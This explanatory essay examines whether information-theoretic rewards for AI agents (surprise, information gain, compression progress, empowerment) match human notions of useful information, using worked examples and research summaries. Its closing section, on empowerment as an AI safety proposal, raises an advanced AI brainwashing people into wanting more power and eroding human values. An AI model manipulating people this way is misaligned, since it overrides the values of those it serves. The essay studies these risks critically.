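# Do information-theoretic objectives for AI agents capture what people mean by useful information?

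## Bits, surprise and the meanings of "useful"

Reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that usually measures progress on a task, such as points in a video game or the distance between a robot and its target. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have also tried rewards that depend only on information. The agent earns these when an observation surprises it, when its predictions improve, or when its actions shape what happens next. These rewards don't require a defined task, so the same formula can be used in a maze or on a robot arm.

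The formulas come from information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948 while working on communication systems at Bell Labs, and they measure information in bits. People rarely have a number of bits in mind when they call information useful, and it is an open question how often an agent that maximises that number will end up with anything a person would call useful.

### Agents, rewards and the word "intrinsic"

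At each step an agent is in some state, a description of its situation. It takes an action, receives a reward and ends up in a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and learning means changing that rule. The usual goal is to maximise the expected sum of rewards over time, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. Often the agent has only partial observations of the state.

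*An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022), a survey, describes two weaknesses of rewards that come from a task. If rewards are rare, the agent may never find one and so have nothing to learn from. What it does learn seldom carries over to other tasks. Infants seem to manage better, since they grasp, throw and bite things without any reward and pick up skills by doing so. Psychologists call doing something for its own sake intrinsic motivation.

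Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, use the example of a child doing homework to distinguish intrinsic motives from internal ones. A child who fears punishment has an extrinsic motive that comes from outside. A child who hopes the homework will lead to a dream job has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. Only a child who enjoys the problems has an intrinsic motive. For machines, Oudeyer and Kaplan draw on the psychologist Daniel Berlyne's 1960s work on novelty, surprise and complexity. They define an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, "independently of their semantics". The formula for interest may use a sensor's readings, but not the fact that the sensor measures temperature or battery charge. A drive to find surprising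 situations of any kind is therefore intrinsic, but a drive to find food is not, even though hunger arises inside the body.

Other researchers define intrinsic reward differently. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) calls a reward intrinsic if the agent can compute it from what it observes during its lifetime, without access to hidden properties of the environment. In *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) call a reward intrinsic if it depends on the agent's own policy. A bonus for actions that the agent rarely takes meets this definition because it shrinks as the action becomes a habit, whereas a reward for sugar does not, because its reward function stays fixed whatever the agent does. The definitions disagree about some cases, such as a fixed reward for a high battery reading, which seems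 to meet Belikov's definition but fails the other two. All three exclude a task score supplied from outside. In the broad sense, an intrinsic objective is a reward that the agent computes from its own interaction with its surroundings, without such a score.

Engineers often combine intrinsic and extrinsic rewards. Aubret and colleagues explain that the common method is a weighted sum, r = α·r_int + β·r_ext, in which either weight may be zero. When β is zero, the agent's only reward comes from the information formula.

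### Counting bits

Ana is about to leave home and must decide whether to take an umbrella. The probability of rain is 0.3. Her phone shows a forecast that, in this example, is always right. A screen in her building's hallway shows a new string of 20 random binary digits every morning.

The surprise of an outcome with probability p is −log₂ p, in bits. Rain has a surprise of 1.74 bits, and a dry day, which is more likely, has a surprise of 0.51. Using the logarithm means that the surprises of independent events add up. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, defended this choice partly by appealing to the intuition that two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one. Any particular string on the hallway screen has a probability of 1 in 2²⁰ (about one in a million), so its surprise is 20 bits.

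Entropy is the average surprise, H = −Σ p log₂ p. For Ana's weather it is 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.7 × 0.51, or about 0.88 bits. It would be one bit if rain and dry weather were equally likely, and zero if one of them were certain. A perfect forecast removes all of this uncertainty, so it carries 0.88 bits. The screen carries 20 bits, more than twenty times as much.

Entropy measures the uncertainty about one variable, and mutual information measures how many bits of that uncertainty are removed, on average, by knowing another variable: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). Suppose Ana's phone is right only nine days in ten, whatever the weather. Checking the forecast then reduces her uncertainty about rain from 0.881 bits to an average of 0.425, so the mutual information between forecast and weather is 0.456 bits. The mutual information between the screen and the weather is zero because the digits have nothing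 to do with rain.

| | Perfect forecast | Forecast right 9 days in 10 | Hallway screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of what Ana sees | 0.88 bits | 0.92 bits | 20 bits |
| Mutual information with the weather | 0.88 bits | 0.46 bits | 0 bits |

Mutual information can be lower than a count of correct symbols. Shannon imagined a line that sends 1,000 random binary digits a second and flips one in a hundred. About 990 digits a second arrive correctly, but the line transmits only 919 bits of information a second, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong. If the noise is so strong that what arrives is independent of what was sent, about half the digits will still be correct by chance, but no information gets through.

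Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that a channel allows, over all the ways of choosing its input. We can treat the fallible forecast as a channel from the weather to Ana's phone. Its capacity is 0.53 bits, which it would reach in a town where it rained on half of all days. In Ana's town, the same forecast delivers 0.46 bits. A channel can therefore carry less information than its capacity. This difference matters a good deal when the channel runs from an agent's actions to their effects, because the agent, unlike Ana, can choose the input.

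The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares beliefs before and after some news. For an old distribution Q and a new one P, it is Σ P log₂(P/Q). When the fallible forecast predicts rain, Ana's probability of rain should rise from 0.3 to 0.79, a divergence of 0.75 bits. When it predicts a dry day, her probability should fall to about 0.05, a divergence of 0.30 bits. The forecast predicts rain on 34% of days and dry weather on the rest, so the average divergence is 0.46 bits. This equals the mutual information, as it does in general. Researchers call this average the information gain. It is the change in belief that an observer should expect from an observation.

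In this example, information gain matches what people care about somewhat better than raw surprise does. The screen does not change Ana's belief about rain, so its information gain about rain is zero. But it changes her belief about the digits by 20 bits every morning. Information gain ranks the forecast above the screen only if someone has first decided which beliefs count. Without that decision, an agent rewarded for surprise has an incentive to stay in the hallway, a trap researchers call the noisy TV.

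### What Shannon left out

Shannon wrote on the first page of his paper that messages often have meaning, but "These semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem." He reasoned that the designer of a telephone line does not know which message someone will choose to send, so the line has to work for all of them. The design therefore depends on the set of possible messages and how probable each is. Shannon excluded meaning only from the problem of accurate transmission, and he offered no theory of which messages are worth having.

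Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, an exposition of Shannon's work for a wider audience, illustrated the exclusion with an example. A sender chooses between two equally likely messages, the full text of the King James Bible and the word "Yes". The choice involves one bit, whichever message is sent. Weaver divided communication into three problems: whether the symbols arrive accurately, whether they convey the intended meaning, and whether that meaning affects the receiver's conduct in the desired way. He thought Shannon's theory applies in the first instance only to accuracy, but that it would also help with the other two problems, since only symbols that get through can convey meaning or affect conduct.

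Weaver used the phrase "useful information" too, but he meant only information that helps the receiver work out what was sent. Noise makes a received signal more varied, which raises its entropy. In the table, the fallible forecast has an entropy of 0.92 bits and the perfect one only 0.88, so if entropy measured useful information, the unreliable phone would give Ana more of it. Weaver called this a semantic trap. He avoided it by subtracting the part of the entropy that noise contributes, here 0.469 bits from 0.925, and called the remainder useful, which is the same 0.456 bits as before. If a neighbour sends Ana the hallway digits over a perfect line, all 20 bits count as useful by Weaver's definition, though they don't help her decide whether to take an umbrella.

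Half a century later Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, argued that information theory could handle relevance after all, provided that someone names a second variable. The relevant information in a signal is then the information it gives about that variable. In a recording of speech, the second variable might be the transcript or the speaker's identity, and each choice makes different features of the sound relevant. Their method looks for a compressed version X̃ of a signal X that minimises I(X̃;X) − β·I(X̃;Y). The first term penalises detail, the second rewards information about the chosen variable Y, and β sets how heavily the second counts against the first. Ana's morning forecast and screen together hold 20.88 bits, and if Y is rain, she can discard 20 of them without losing any information about it.

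This ranks the forecast above the screen using Shannon's own quantities, but it leaves open where Y comes from. *The information bottleneck method* takes the relevant variable as given. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) gives a small example of why the choice of variable matters. A source W feeds a code X, which feeds a second code. X preserves one bit about W and the second code preserves one bit about X, yet the second code retains only half a bit about W. A different channel with the same capacity keeps the part that concerns W. Since the two channels have equal capacity, an outside observer with a question in mind has to specify that W is what matters.

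An engineer who tells an agent to track rain supplies the kind of meaning that Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition excludes from intrinsic rewards. Shannon left meaning aside because his problem did not need it, whereas their definition requires its absence. Intrinsic rewards therefore have to be defended indirectly, on the grounds that an agent that learns a lot, or can do a lot, will probably be well prepared for whatever task comes later. Aubret and colleagues take roughly this view when they credit intrinsic motivation with knowledge and skills that make new tasks easier to learn. Belikov is more doubtful. He thinks that all information-based rewards can leave an agent stuck on a source of noise or an easily controlled toy, and that changes to the agent alone probably cannot solve this.

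### Four meanings of "useful"

Part of the disagreement is about what "useful" means. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, distinguish "syntactic" information, meaning statistical correlation of the sort Shannon measured, from semantic information, which has significance for some system. "Statistical information" is a plainer name for the syntactic kind. But "significance" can mean several things, and people mean at least four of them when they call information useful.

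**It improves understanding.** Information is useful in this sense if it helps the recipient later predict or explain things beyond the observation itself. A lesson on why falling air pressure tends to bring rain clearly qualifies, since it applies to many days. The hallway screen doesn't improve Ana's understanding, because once she knows that the digits are random, reading a thousand more strings will not help her predict the next one.

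**It gives control.** Information is useful in this sense if it lets the recipient bring about more than before. Belikov defines a closely related measure, empowerment, as the channel capacity from an agent's action to the state that follows. Empowerment is also counted in bits, regardless of their content. A keypad that sets the hallway digits would give Ana 20 bits of influence over her surroundings but wouldn't help her stay dry.

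**It is true and about something.** Information is useful in this sense if it represents some part of the world and does so correctly, though theories differ on what it takes for a signal to represent anything. Mutual information doesn't measure whether a signal is correct. Suppose a forecast always gets the weather backwards, announcing sun before every wet day and rain before every dry one. Its mutual information with the weather is 0.88 bits, the same as a perfect forecast's, because anyone who knows the pattern can reverse it. Yet every announcement is false, and a visitor who takes the forecast literally will get wet.

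**It serves a purpose.** Information is useful in this sense if it helps someone decide better, reach a goal or stay alive. Kolchinsky and Wolpert give the example of a trader who learns something about tomorrow's share prices. They also point out that if an outside scientist assigns the goal, the information has meaning for the scientist but perhaps none for the system under study. Their own proposal starts from the system's survival. Ana's purpose is clear, but if she carries an umbrella every day regardless, the perfect forecast changes nothing she does, even though it is true and holds 0.88 bits about the weather. If the forecast could change what she does, calculating its value to her would require utilities, which bits do not contain.

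A piece of information can pass some of these tests and fail others. The age of a distant galaxy may improve an astronomer's understanding without giving anyone control over anything. A false report of snow can serve Ana's purpose if it makes her take the umbrella and it rains instead. The result of each test also depends on who receives the information, which could be the agent or the person it works for. An intrinsic objective, which the agent computes from its own interactions, may show a gain for the agent even when the person has learned nothing and can do no more than before.

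## Curiosity: useful information improves the agent's model

Researchers who build curious agents hold that information is useful when it improves the agent's model of the world, meaning whatever it uses to predict what happens next. They can't say in advance which tasks the agent will face, but they expect an agent that can predict the effects of its actions to learn almost any task faster.

In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber (2008) makes this argument in terms of planning. A short explanation of past observations usually relies on some regularity, and an agent that knows the regularity can plan better, whatever its goal. An ideal learner with unlimited computing time could discover whether exploring is useful. Real agents have limited time and may rarely receive a task reward, so Schmidhuber would build curiosity in from the start. He explicitly assumes that a better explanation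 of the past can only help with later tasks, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity harms the agent. Even if he is right, an agent with limited time can't use this assumption to decide what to learn first.

Some biologists go further and treat curiosity as an end in itself. Moreno-Bote and colleagues point to monkeys that give up rewards to get information that brings them none, and to rats that prefer exploring a maze to sitting in a cage full of food. In their view, animals eat so that they can go on exploring. Engineers mostly make the more modest, testable claim that curiosity prepares an agent for later tasks.

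### Rewarding errors, or the fall in errors

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) defined curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of the environment's reactions. An earlier design by Schmidhuber rewarded the agent whenever its model made a wrong prediction. The model learns from each mistake, so the errors in a familiar place shrink, the reward there dwindles and the agent moves on, which Schmidhuber called boredom.

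Rewarding an agent for its model's prediction errors works as long as the model can learn to avoid them. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and the agent scores heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best possible prediction is 0.7, which still gives an average squared error of 0.21 per toss, so the agent could keep earning reward by tossing the coin forever.

Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward learning progress, the fall in the model's prediction error. A second module estimates how reliable the model is in each situation, and the agent's reward is the change in that estimate after a new observation. Once the model has learned the coin's bias, the agent gets no reward for further tosses. He tested the idea in an artificial world with 100 states, where some reactions were random and others followed rules. The model's error on the rule-governed reactions fell up to ten times faster than with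 random exploration.

Learning progress is hard to measure when observations are images, because the agent has to compare its errors before and after learning in many different situations. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) knew of no computationally feasible way to do this. They went back to rewarding prediction error, but changed what the agent has to predict. To illustrate the problem with predicting pixels, they described an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent can never predict every pixel, and the leaves don't matter to it.

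Their system first turns each image s into a short list of features, φ(s). It learns these features by looking at two successive images and guessing which action the agent took in between. Leaves don't help with that guess, so the system has no incentive to represent them. A second network then predicts the next features from the current ones and the action, and its error is the reward:

r = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

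Here φ̂ is the prediction, φ is what the agent actually finds, and η sets the size of the reward.

In a maze built from the game Doom, with the goal about 350 steps away, this agent learned to reach the goal in 66% of training runs. An agent without curiosity never reached the goal, and neither did one rewarded for errors in predicting pixels. In Super Mario Bros, with no reward from the game, the agent learned to cross more than 30% of the first level and to kill or dodge enemies. Pathak and colleagues suggest that it learned to survive because dying kept it from seeing new parts of the game.

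Some of this learning carried over. After further curiosity training on the second level, the agent got farther than one that had trained only on that level for the same number of steps. On the third level, further training made it worse, cutting its average distance from 319 to 98. The agent reached an obstacle it couldn't pass and ran out of new things to see, so curiosity no longer rewarded the skills it had learned, and its policy slowly degenerated.

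Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to cover things that affect the agent but that it cannot control, such as a car driven by someone else. But the agent can guess its own last action without knowing about that car, so the method can also filter out dangers, not just irrelevant details such as moving leaves.

### Compression progress

A good predictor can also store data in fewer bits, because it only has to record where its predictions fail. In *Driven by Compression Progress*, Schmidhuber turns this into a reward:

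r = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

C is the number of bits the model needs to store everything the agent has observed so far. Both models have to compress the same history, because otherwise more predictable observations could be mistaken for a better model. If 1,000 tosses of the biased coin give 700 heads, a model that assumes a fair coin needs 1,000 bits to store them. A model that has learned the bias needs about 881, plus a few to record the bias itself. The agent receives a little under 119 bits of reward for learning the bias, and receives them only once.

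Schmidhuber thinks the same principle explains a good deal of human culture. In his theory, a thing is beautiful to an observer if that observer can encode it in few bits, and interesting while the number of bits is falling. A dark room is boring because there is nothing left to compress, and so is a screen of white noise, because it can't be compressed at all. People tire of a song they have just heard ten times, but they may also dislike one whose pattern they can't detect. He suggests the latter is one reason Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop. Newton's law of gravity was a great discovery because one short formula compresses observations of countless falling objects. Artists and comedians also reveal unexpected regularities, according to Schmidhuber, though their audiences may not be able to describe them.

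This explains why the same thing can fascinate a beginner and bore an expert, and why noise interests neither of them. But the paper's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and includes Schmidhuber's grin as he learned to juggle. He proposed asking people to rate their enjoyment as their predictions improved, to see whether enjoyment peaks when they are learning fastest.

Compression progress has a different problem as an account of useful information. It scores a regularity by how much it shortens the description of the agent's own history. Learning the location of a fire exit saves almost no bits, because most people never need it. The pattern on the office carpet appears in every glance at the floor, so learning it could save far more.

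### Information gain

Information gain, the expected change in belief, can itself be the reward. If θ stands for the unknown facts and o for the next observation, it is

IG = E[ D_KL( p(θ | o) ‖ p(θ) ) ]

For the coin, θ is the probability of heads. A Beta distribution with parameters a and b is a common way to describe a belief about θ. Under Beta(1, 1), every value of θ is equally likely. Each head adds one to a, each tail adds one to b, and the expected probability of heads is a/(a + b).

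Suppose the first toss is heads. The belief changes from a flat density of 1 to a density of 2θ, which favours coins that land heads more often. The divergence is

∫₀¹ 2θ · log₂(2θ) dθ = 1 − 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.279 bits.

Tails would give the same number by symmetry, so the information gain of the first toss is 0.279 bits. For later tosses, it is easier to calculate the gain as the entropy of the next toss minus the average entropy it would have if the agent knew the bias. After ten tosses with seven heads, the gain is 0.918 − 0.861 = 0.057 bits.

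| Tosses seen | Belief | Expected chance of heads | Average surprise of next toss | Information gain of next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 1.00 bits | 0.279 bits |
| 10 (7 heads) | Beta(8, 4) | 0.67 | 0.92 bits | 0.057 bits |
| 1,000 (700 heads) | Beta(701, 301) | 0.70 | 0.88 bits | 0.0007 bits |

After a thousand tosses of a coin, the next toss is still almost as surprising as the first, but the agent learns about 400 times less from it, so an agent that seeks information gain will stop tossing the coin.

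*Receding Horizon Curiosity* (Schultheis, Belousov and colleagues, 2019) used this idea to test whether learning without a task helps with tasks later. The agent learned a model of a simulated system, such as a pendulum or a pole balanced on a cart. It kept a belief about the model's parameters and planned sequences of actions to reduce its uncertainty about them. The researchers then used the model to solve a control task. Their method reached good performance with less exploration than agents that received bonuses for prediction error or for information gain one step at a time. This supports learning broadly, but a pendulum is an easy case because there is so little to learn about it that nearly all of it helps with swinging it upright. In a city or a library, most of what an agent could learn is irrelevant to any given task.

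As with the hallway screen, the gain depends on which beliefs we count. The gain fades as the agent learns the coin's bias, which is fixed, but a belief about how each toss has landed gains another 0.88 bits at every look. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025) describes an exploring vehicle whose reward is closer to this second kind. In addition to its task reward, the vehicle receives a bonus for the divergence between its beliefs about its current situation before and after each observation. This bonus need not fade when the model is as good as it can get, because new situations keep arising.

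### Curiosity alongside preferences

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that combines curiosity with preferences in a single formula. As Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, explains, the agent favours plans with low expected free energy, which for a single step is approximately

G = −E[log P(o)] − E[ D_KL( Q(s | o) ‖ Q(s) ) ]

P(o) describes the observations the agent prefers as if it expected them, and Q is its belief about the hidden state s of the world. The first term is large when the agent expects outcomes it doesn't want. The second, the epistemic term, subtracts the information gain. If the agent has no preferences, only the epistemic term is left.

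Suppose Ana has no forecast and no umbrella, the chance of rain is 0.3, and she can only check the weather by stepping outside. Doing so would give her 0.88 bits of information. If her preference distribution gives staying dry a probability of 0.99, the penalty for getting wet is 6.6 bits, and the average penalty for going out is 2.0 bits. G is then 1.12 for going out and 0.01 for staying in, so she stays in. A weaker preference of 0.8 lowers the penalty for getting wet but leaves the information unchanged. G is then 0.04 for going out and 0.32 for staying in, so she goes out to look.

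An epistemic term doesn't always make an agent roam, either. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026) simulated agents on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. An agent could tell whether a source held food only by standing on it. Its only preference was to avoid running out of energy. The active inference agents mostly stayed near one source, where they could eat and check whether there was food. Agents designed to keep their future paths as varied as possible travelled between the two.

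In this theory, the agent weighs information against everything else it wants. Those other preferences must come from outside the epistemic term, perhaps from evolution or an engineer.

### Curious language models

Large language models (LLMs) can act as agents by issuing commands and reading the results. Unlike the agents in the early experiments, they start out knowing a great deal about the world, but they still get stuck. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that repeat a failed command until they run out of steps.

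Dupty and colleagues worried that rewarding new observations would lead the agent into varied but irrelevant behaviour, so they penalised repeated ones instead. Each time an observation repeats one from the same episode, the agent loses one fortieth of the reward for completing the task. They trained two copies of a small model on simulated household chores, one with the penalty and one without. In rooms that neither had seen before, the penalty cut the share of repeated observations from 62% to 37% and raised the share of episodes in which the agent found the object it needed from 65% to 86%. In this design, the task reward determines what is worth finding, and the information signal only discourages wasted steps.

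Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue in the position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) that LLM agents explore randomly rather than curiously. Generating a hundred different answers varies a model's output without improving the model. Some methods described as curiosity reward an LLM for output that is surprising by its own predictions, which gives it no information about the world. In their view, a curious agent has to predict how its environment will respond, improve those predictions as it goes, choose actions for what they are likely to teach it, and retain what it learned after the text in its context window is gone. If nobody has given it a question, it also has to find one. An agent studying a new material, for example, would keep several hypotheses and run the experiment that best distinguishes between them. By this standard, a penalty for repetition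 isn't curiosity, because it involves no prediction of what an action will teach.

One objection is that LLMs do learn from what they read during a task, even though their weights stay fixed. Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this, but reply that such an agent still doesn't choose its actions in order to learn, and that it loses what it learned when the context is cleared. The first reply is stronger. A person with amnesia can be curious, so lasting memory seems necessary for accumulating knowledge but not for curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues also discuss WorldLLM, a system that revises written hypotheses about its environment and seeks out observations that test them. It did better with a reward for prediction error than with one for learning progress, which was hard to estimate. Pathak and colleagues had much the same difficulty with images in 2017.

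LLM agents can also find information and fail to use it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) planted task solutions in the agents' environments, then measured separately how often the agents came across a solution and how often they acted on it. Instructions to explore and more time to reason both helped, and limiting the agents to a command line roughly doubled how often they acted on what they found. Even with the best settings, the agents ignored the solutions they had discovered in most runs. An agent rewarded only for new observations would get the same reward for opening the file with the answer and moving on as for opening it and using the answer.

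## Empowerment: useful information gives control

An agent can know a place well and still be unable to change anything there. Some researchers therefore reward influence instead of knowledge. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, defined empowerment as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its own later observations:

E = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), over all distributions p(aⁿ)

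Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and Sₜ₊ₙ is the sensor reading after the last of them. Because the formula takes the maximum over every way of choosing actions, it measures what the agent could do from its current state, not what it actually does. An agent that seeks empowerment calculates this number for each state it could move to next and picks the state with the highest. Salge and Polani (2017) explain in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that such an agent might like to stand where it could jump off a cliff, but it wouldn't jump, because it would have fewer options at the bottom.

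### Why control might be worth having

Klyubin and colleagues wanted a measure of how well an agent is doing that would work for any species or robot. Evolution and engineers usually solve this case by case, for example with a target body temperature or a score for distance travelled. But very different creatures seem to strive for similar things. A high-ranking chimpanzee has more choice of mates, and a person with money can do more with their day. In the board game Othello, the player with more available moves is usually better off. People can follow the same rule of thumb, "everything else being equal, keep your options open," when they don't know what to do next.

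*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2011) gives the example of a goalkeeper facing a penalty. A goalkeeper who knows nothing about the kicker stands in the middle of the goal, where either side is within reach.

Klyubin and colleagues also suggested that a drive for control helps animals survive, because they can use it to judge whether things are getting better or worse without a long history of successes and failures to learn from. Their experiments in small grid worlds don't test this evolutionary hypothesis. The rule itself only ranks situations for an agent that has no goal yet. Most people who have a goal give up some options to reach it, and the rule doesn't specify which ones they should keep.

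### Counting options on a grid

Suppose an agent on a grid can step in four directions or stay where it is, and its sensor reports its position. A step into a wall leaves it in place. When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results.

| Where the agent stands | Distinguishable outcomes of one action | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
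| Corner | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Dead end of a corridor | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Conveyor belt that overrides every action | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

The agent still has five actions in the corner, but two of them run into walls and have the same result as staying put. On the conveyor belt, it would have no empowerment even with a hundred actions.

Empowerment grows with the number of steps. In five steps on open floor, the agent can reach 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. A fixed box blocked some paths, so empowerment fell slightly near it. When the agent could push the box, empowerment near it rose to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could produce about 220 combinations of its own position and the box's. When they removed the box from the agent's sensor readings, empowerment returned to 5.93 bits everywhere, even though the agent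 could still push the box.

They also suggested modelling death as a state in which all actions have the same effect. Being eaten by a predator then reduces the agent's empowerment to zero, so the agent has a reason to avoid predators without a separate penalty for dying.

Empowerment also depends on the number of steps considered. Belikov describes an environment that takes two binary actions and then shows whether they differed. If one action is chosen at random, the other has no measurable influence on the result, but an agent that chooses both controls one bit.

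Jung and colleagues calculated three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi, a standard reinforcement learning problem with 500 states. Empowerment was high in the middle of the map and low in the corners. It also rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the car, near the destination. These are the places a taxi driver would head for, although nobody had rewarded the agent for carrying passengers. But the designers had given the taxi actions for picking people up and dropping them off, so part of the task was already built in.

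### Why noise earns nothing

We can split the mutual information inside empowerment into two terms:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Kiefer calls these two terms variety and controllability. The first term is large when many outcomes are possible. The second subtracts whatever uncertainty remains once we know the action. Suppose a trapdoor drops the agent onto one of five cells at random. The outcomes are as varied as on open floor (2.32 bits), but knowing the action doesn't help predict them, so the second term is also 2.32 bits and empowerment is zero. A reward for surprise would give the agent 2.32 bits for every fall, however many times it fell.

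Likewise, watching the hallway screen gives Ana no empowerment, however surprising the digits are. If the screen had a button that replaced the digits with new random ones, she could choose between keeping the old string and getting an unpredictable one, which would give her about one bit. The keypad would still give her all 20 bits, so an agent that ignores the screen's noise could spend all its time at the keypad.

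Partial noise lowers empowerment without removing it. A two-way switch that works nine times out of ten has a capacity of 0.53 bits, the same as the fallible forecast. Ignorance also lowers empowerment. Salge and Polani note that an agent with a poor model can't tell what its actions would do in unfamiliar places, so it estimates that its empowerment there is low. At first it may avoid complicated surroundings and other agents, which a curious agent would seek out. There may be a more general conflict between control and learning. In a talk summarised in Sensorimotor AI's *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2026), David Abel proved that no agent can maximise both its empowerment and its plasticity, which is how much its observations influence its actions.

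The measure sometimes needs added noise. If a robot can move to any position along a line with perfect precision, every action has a distinct result, and every state gets the maximum score. Jung and colleagues therefore added a little random noise to their simulations. They interpret this noise as the limited precision of a real robot's movements or sensors. The robot's measured control then depends partly on how much noise the designer assumes.

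### Learning skills that differ

Empowerment is hard to calculate over long periods because the number of possible action sequences grows so quickly. With five actions, there are almost ten million possible ten-step sequences. Skill discovery avoids listing them all by having the agent learn a limited number of behaviours that lead to recognisably different states. Two well-known methods are Variational Intrinsic Control (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) and DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need" (Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018).

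The agent starts each episode by drawing a label z, say a number from 1 to 8, and its policy takes the label as an extra input. The aim is to maximise I(Z; S), the mutual information between the label and the states the agent reaches. Calculating this exactly would require knowing how probable each label is given a state, so a second network, the discriminator, learns to guess the label from the state. The agent's reward is

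r = log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z)

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct label and p is the probability of drawing that label. With eight equally likely labels, the agent earns 3 bits if the discriminator is certain and right, 2 bits if it gives the correct label a probability of one half, and nothing if it is guessing. Belikov shows that the average reward can't exceed the true mutual information, and that it gets closer as the discriminator improves.

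Variational Intrinsic Control scores a skill by its final state and learns how often to choose each skill. DIAYN scores every state along the way, chooses all skills with equal probability, and adds a bonus for varied actions within each skill. Simulated robots trained with DIAYN learned to run and do flips with no task reward. But the discriminator can tell skills apart by any visible difference, including one that nobody cares about.

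### Empowering the person instead of the robot

A robot that gains control for itself doesn't necessarily help anyone else. Salge and Polani proposed that robots should also look after the empowerment of the people around them, as a substitute for the three laws Isaac Asimov invented for his science fiction in 1942. Asimov's robots must not harm humans or let them come to harm, must obey them, and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. To follow these laws, a robot would have to understand what "harm" means, which even lawyers disagree about.

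In place of the first law, the robot maximises the person's empowerment, which is the capacity of the channel from their actions to their senses. Salge and Polani simulated a room in which a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't damage the robot. The person's empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam, because they could then walk past. It was low when the robot stood next to them and got in their way. The robot needs a model of what the person can do and perceive, but not of where they want to go.

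Instead of having the robot obey, Salge and Polani have it maximise the capacity from the person's actions to the robot's senses, which they call transfer empowerment. This gives the robot a reason to stay where the person can affect it and to respond predictably. The measure rewards any consistent response. A robot that always turns left when someone waves it to the right scores as well as one that turns right, just as the backwards forecast carried as much information as the perfect one. Salge and Polani expect people to learn which gesture produces which movement. That seems reasonable for steering a robot around a room, but less so for an emergency command that someone gives only once.

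The robot's own empowerment stands in for the third law, and it can conflict with the other two. In one simulation, the robot shut down whenever a person came close, so the person could stop it by walking towards it. This control raised transfer empowerment near the person but lowered the robot's own empowerment.

Salge and Polani considered ranking the three measures, as Asimov ranked his laws, but a robot can almost always find some tiny gain in the person's empowerment, so it would never get to the other two. They had no principled way to choose the weights for a weighted sum. They suspect that the person's empowerment would be enough if the robot looked far enough ahead. Such a robot might let someone get a scratch in order to save all the other robots in the world, since people can do more with robots than without them. This is a conjecture, and the robots in their simulations look only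 a few steps ahead. They acknowledge that environmental laws would also score badly on the measure over such short periods, because these laws restrict what people can do now to prevent damage later.

### Is empowering people nearly enough?

Jacob Cannell's *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to AI systems more capable than people. Cannell argues that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and "simply needs to empower us." The argument relies on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things along the way, such as knowledge, resources and staying alive. If this is true of people, an AI that gives them more power will help them whatever they ultimately want. An advanced AI will also need models of itself and of others, so a selfish AI and an altruistic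 one might differ only in whose empowerment they maximise.

Cannell expects the best plan for gaining power and the best plan for satisfying a person's values to converge as the planning horizon grows. Over short periods they can differ. For example, a person may value a good meal, which costs money and brings no lasting power. Cannell would therefore have the AI learn what people value in the short term, which is why the title says "almost".

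Several commenters objected. Charlie Steiner thought such an AI would have people gather resources and never spend them. Cannell agreed that pure empowerment favours saving, and suggested correcting for this by using learned values or giving the distant future less weight. These corrections bring back some of the work the proposal was meant to avoid, although Cannell thinks short-term values are much easier to learn than long-term ones.

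Another commenter asked why the AI wouldn't brainwash people into wanting more power, since that would make them more powerful for the rest of their lives. Cannell replied that the AI could create wealth more effectively by itself, and that it would have to preserve a person's identity for their empowerment to mean anything. But preserving identity protects only what the AI's definition of identity includes. Cannell concedes in the post that an AI maximising only our empowerment might eventually strip away some human values.

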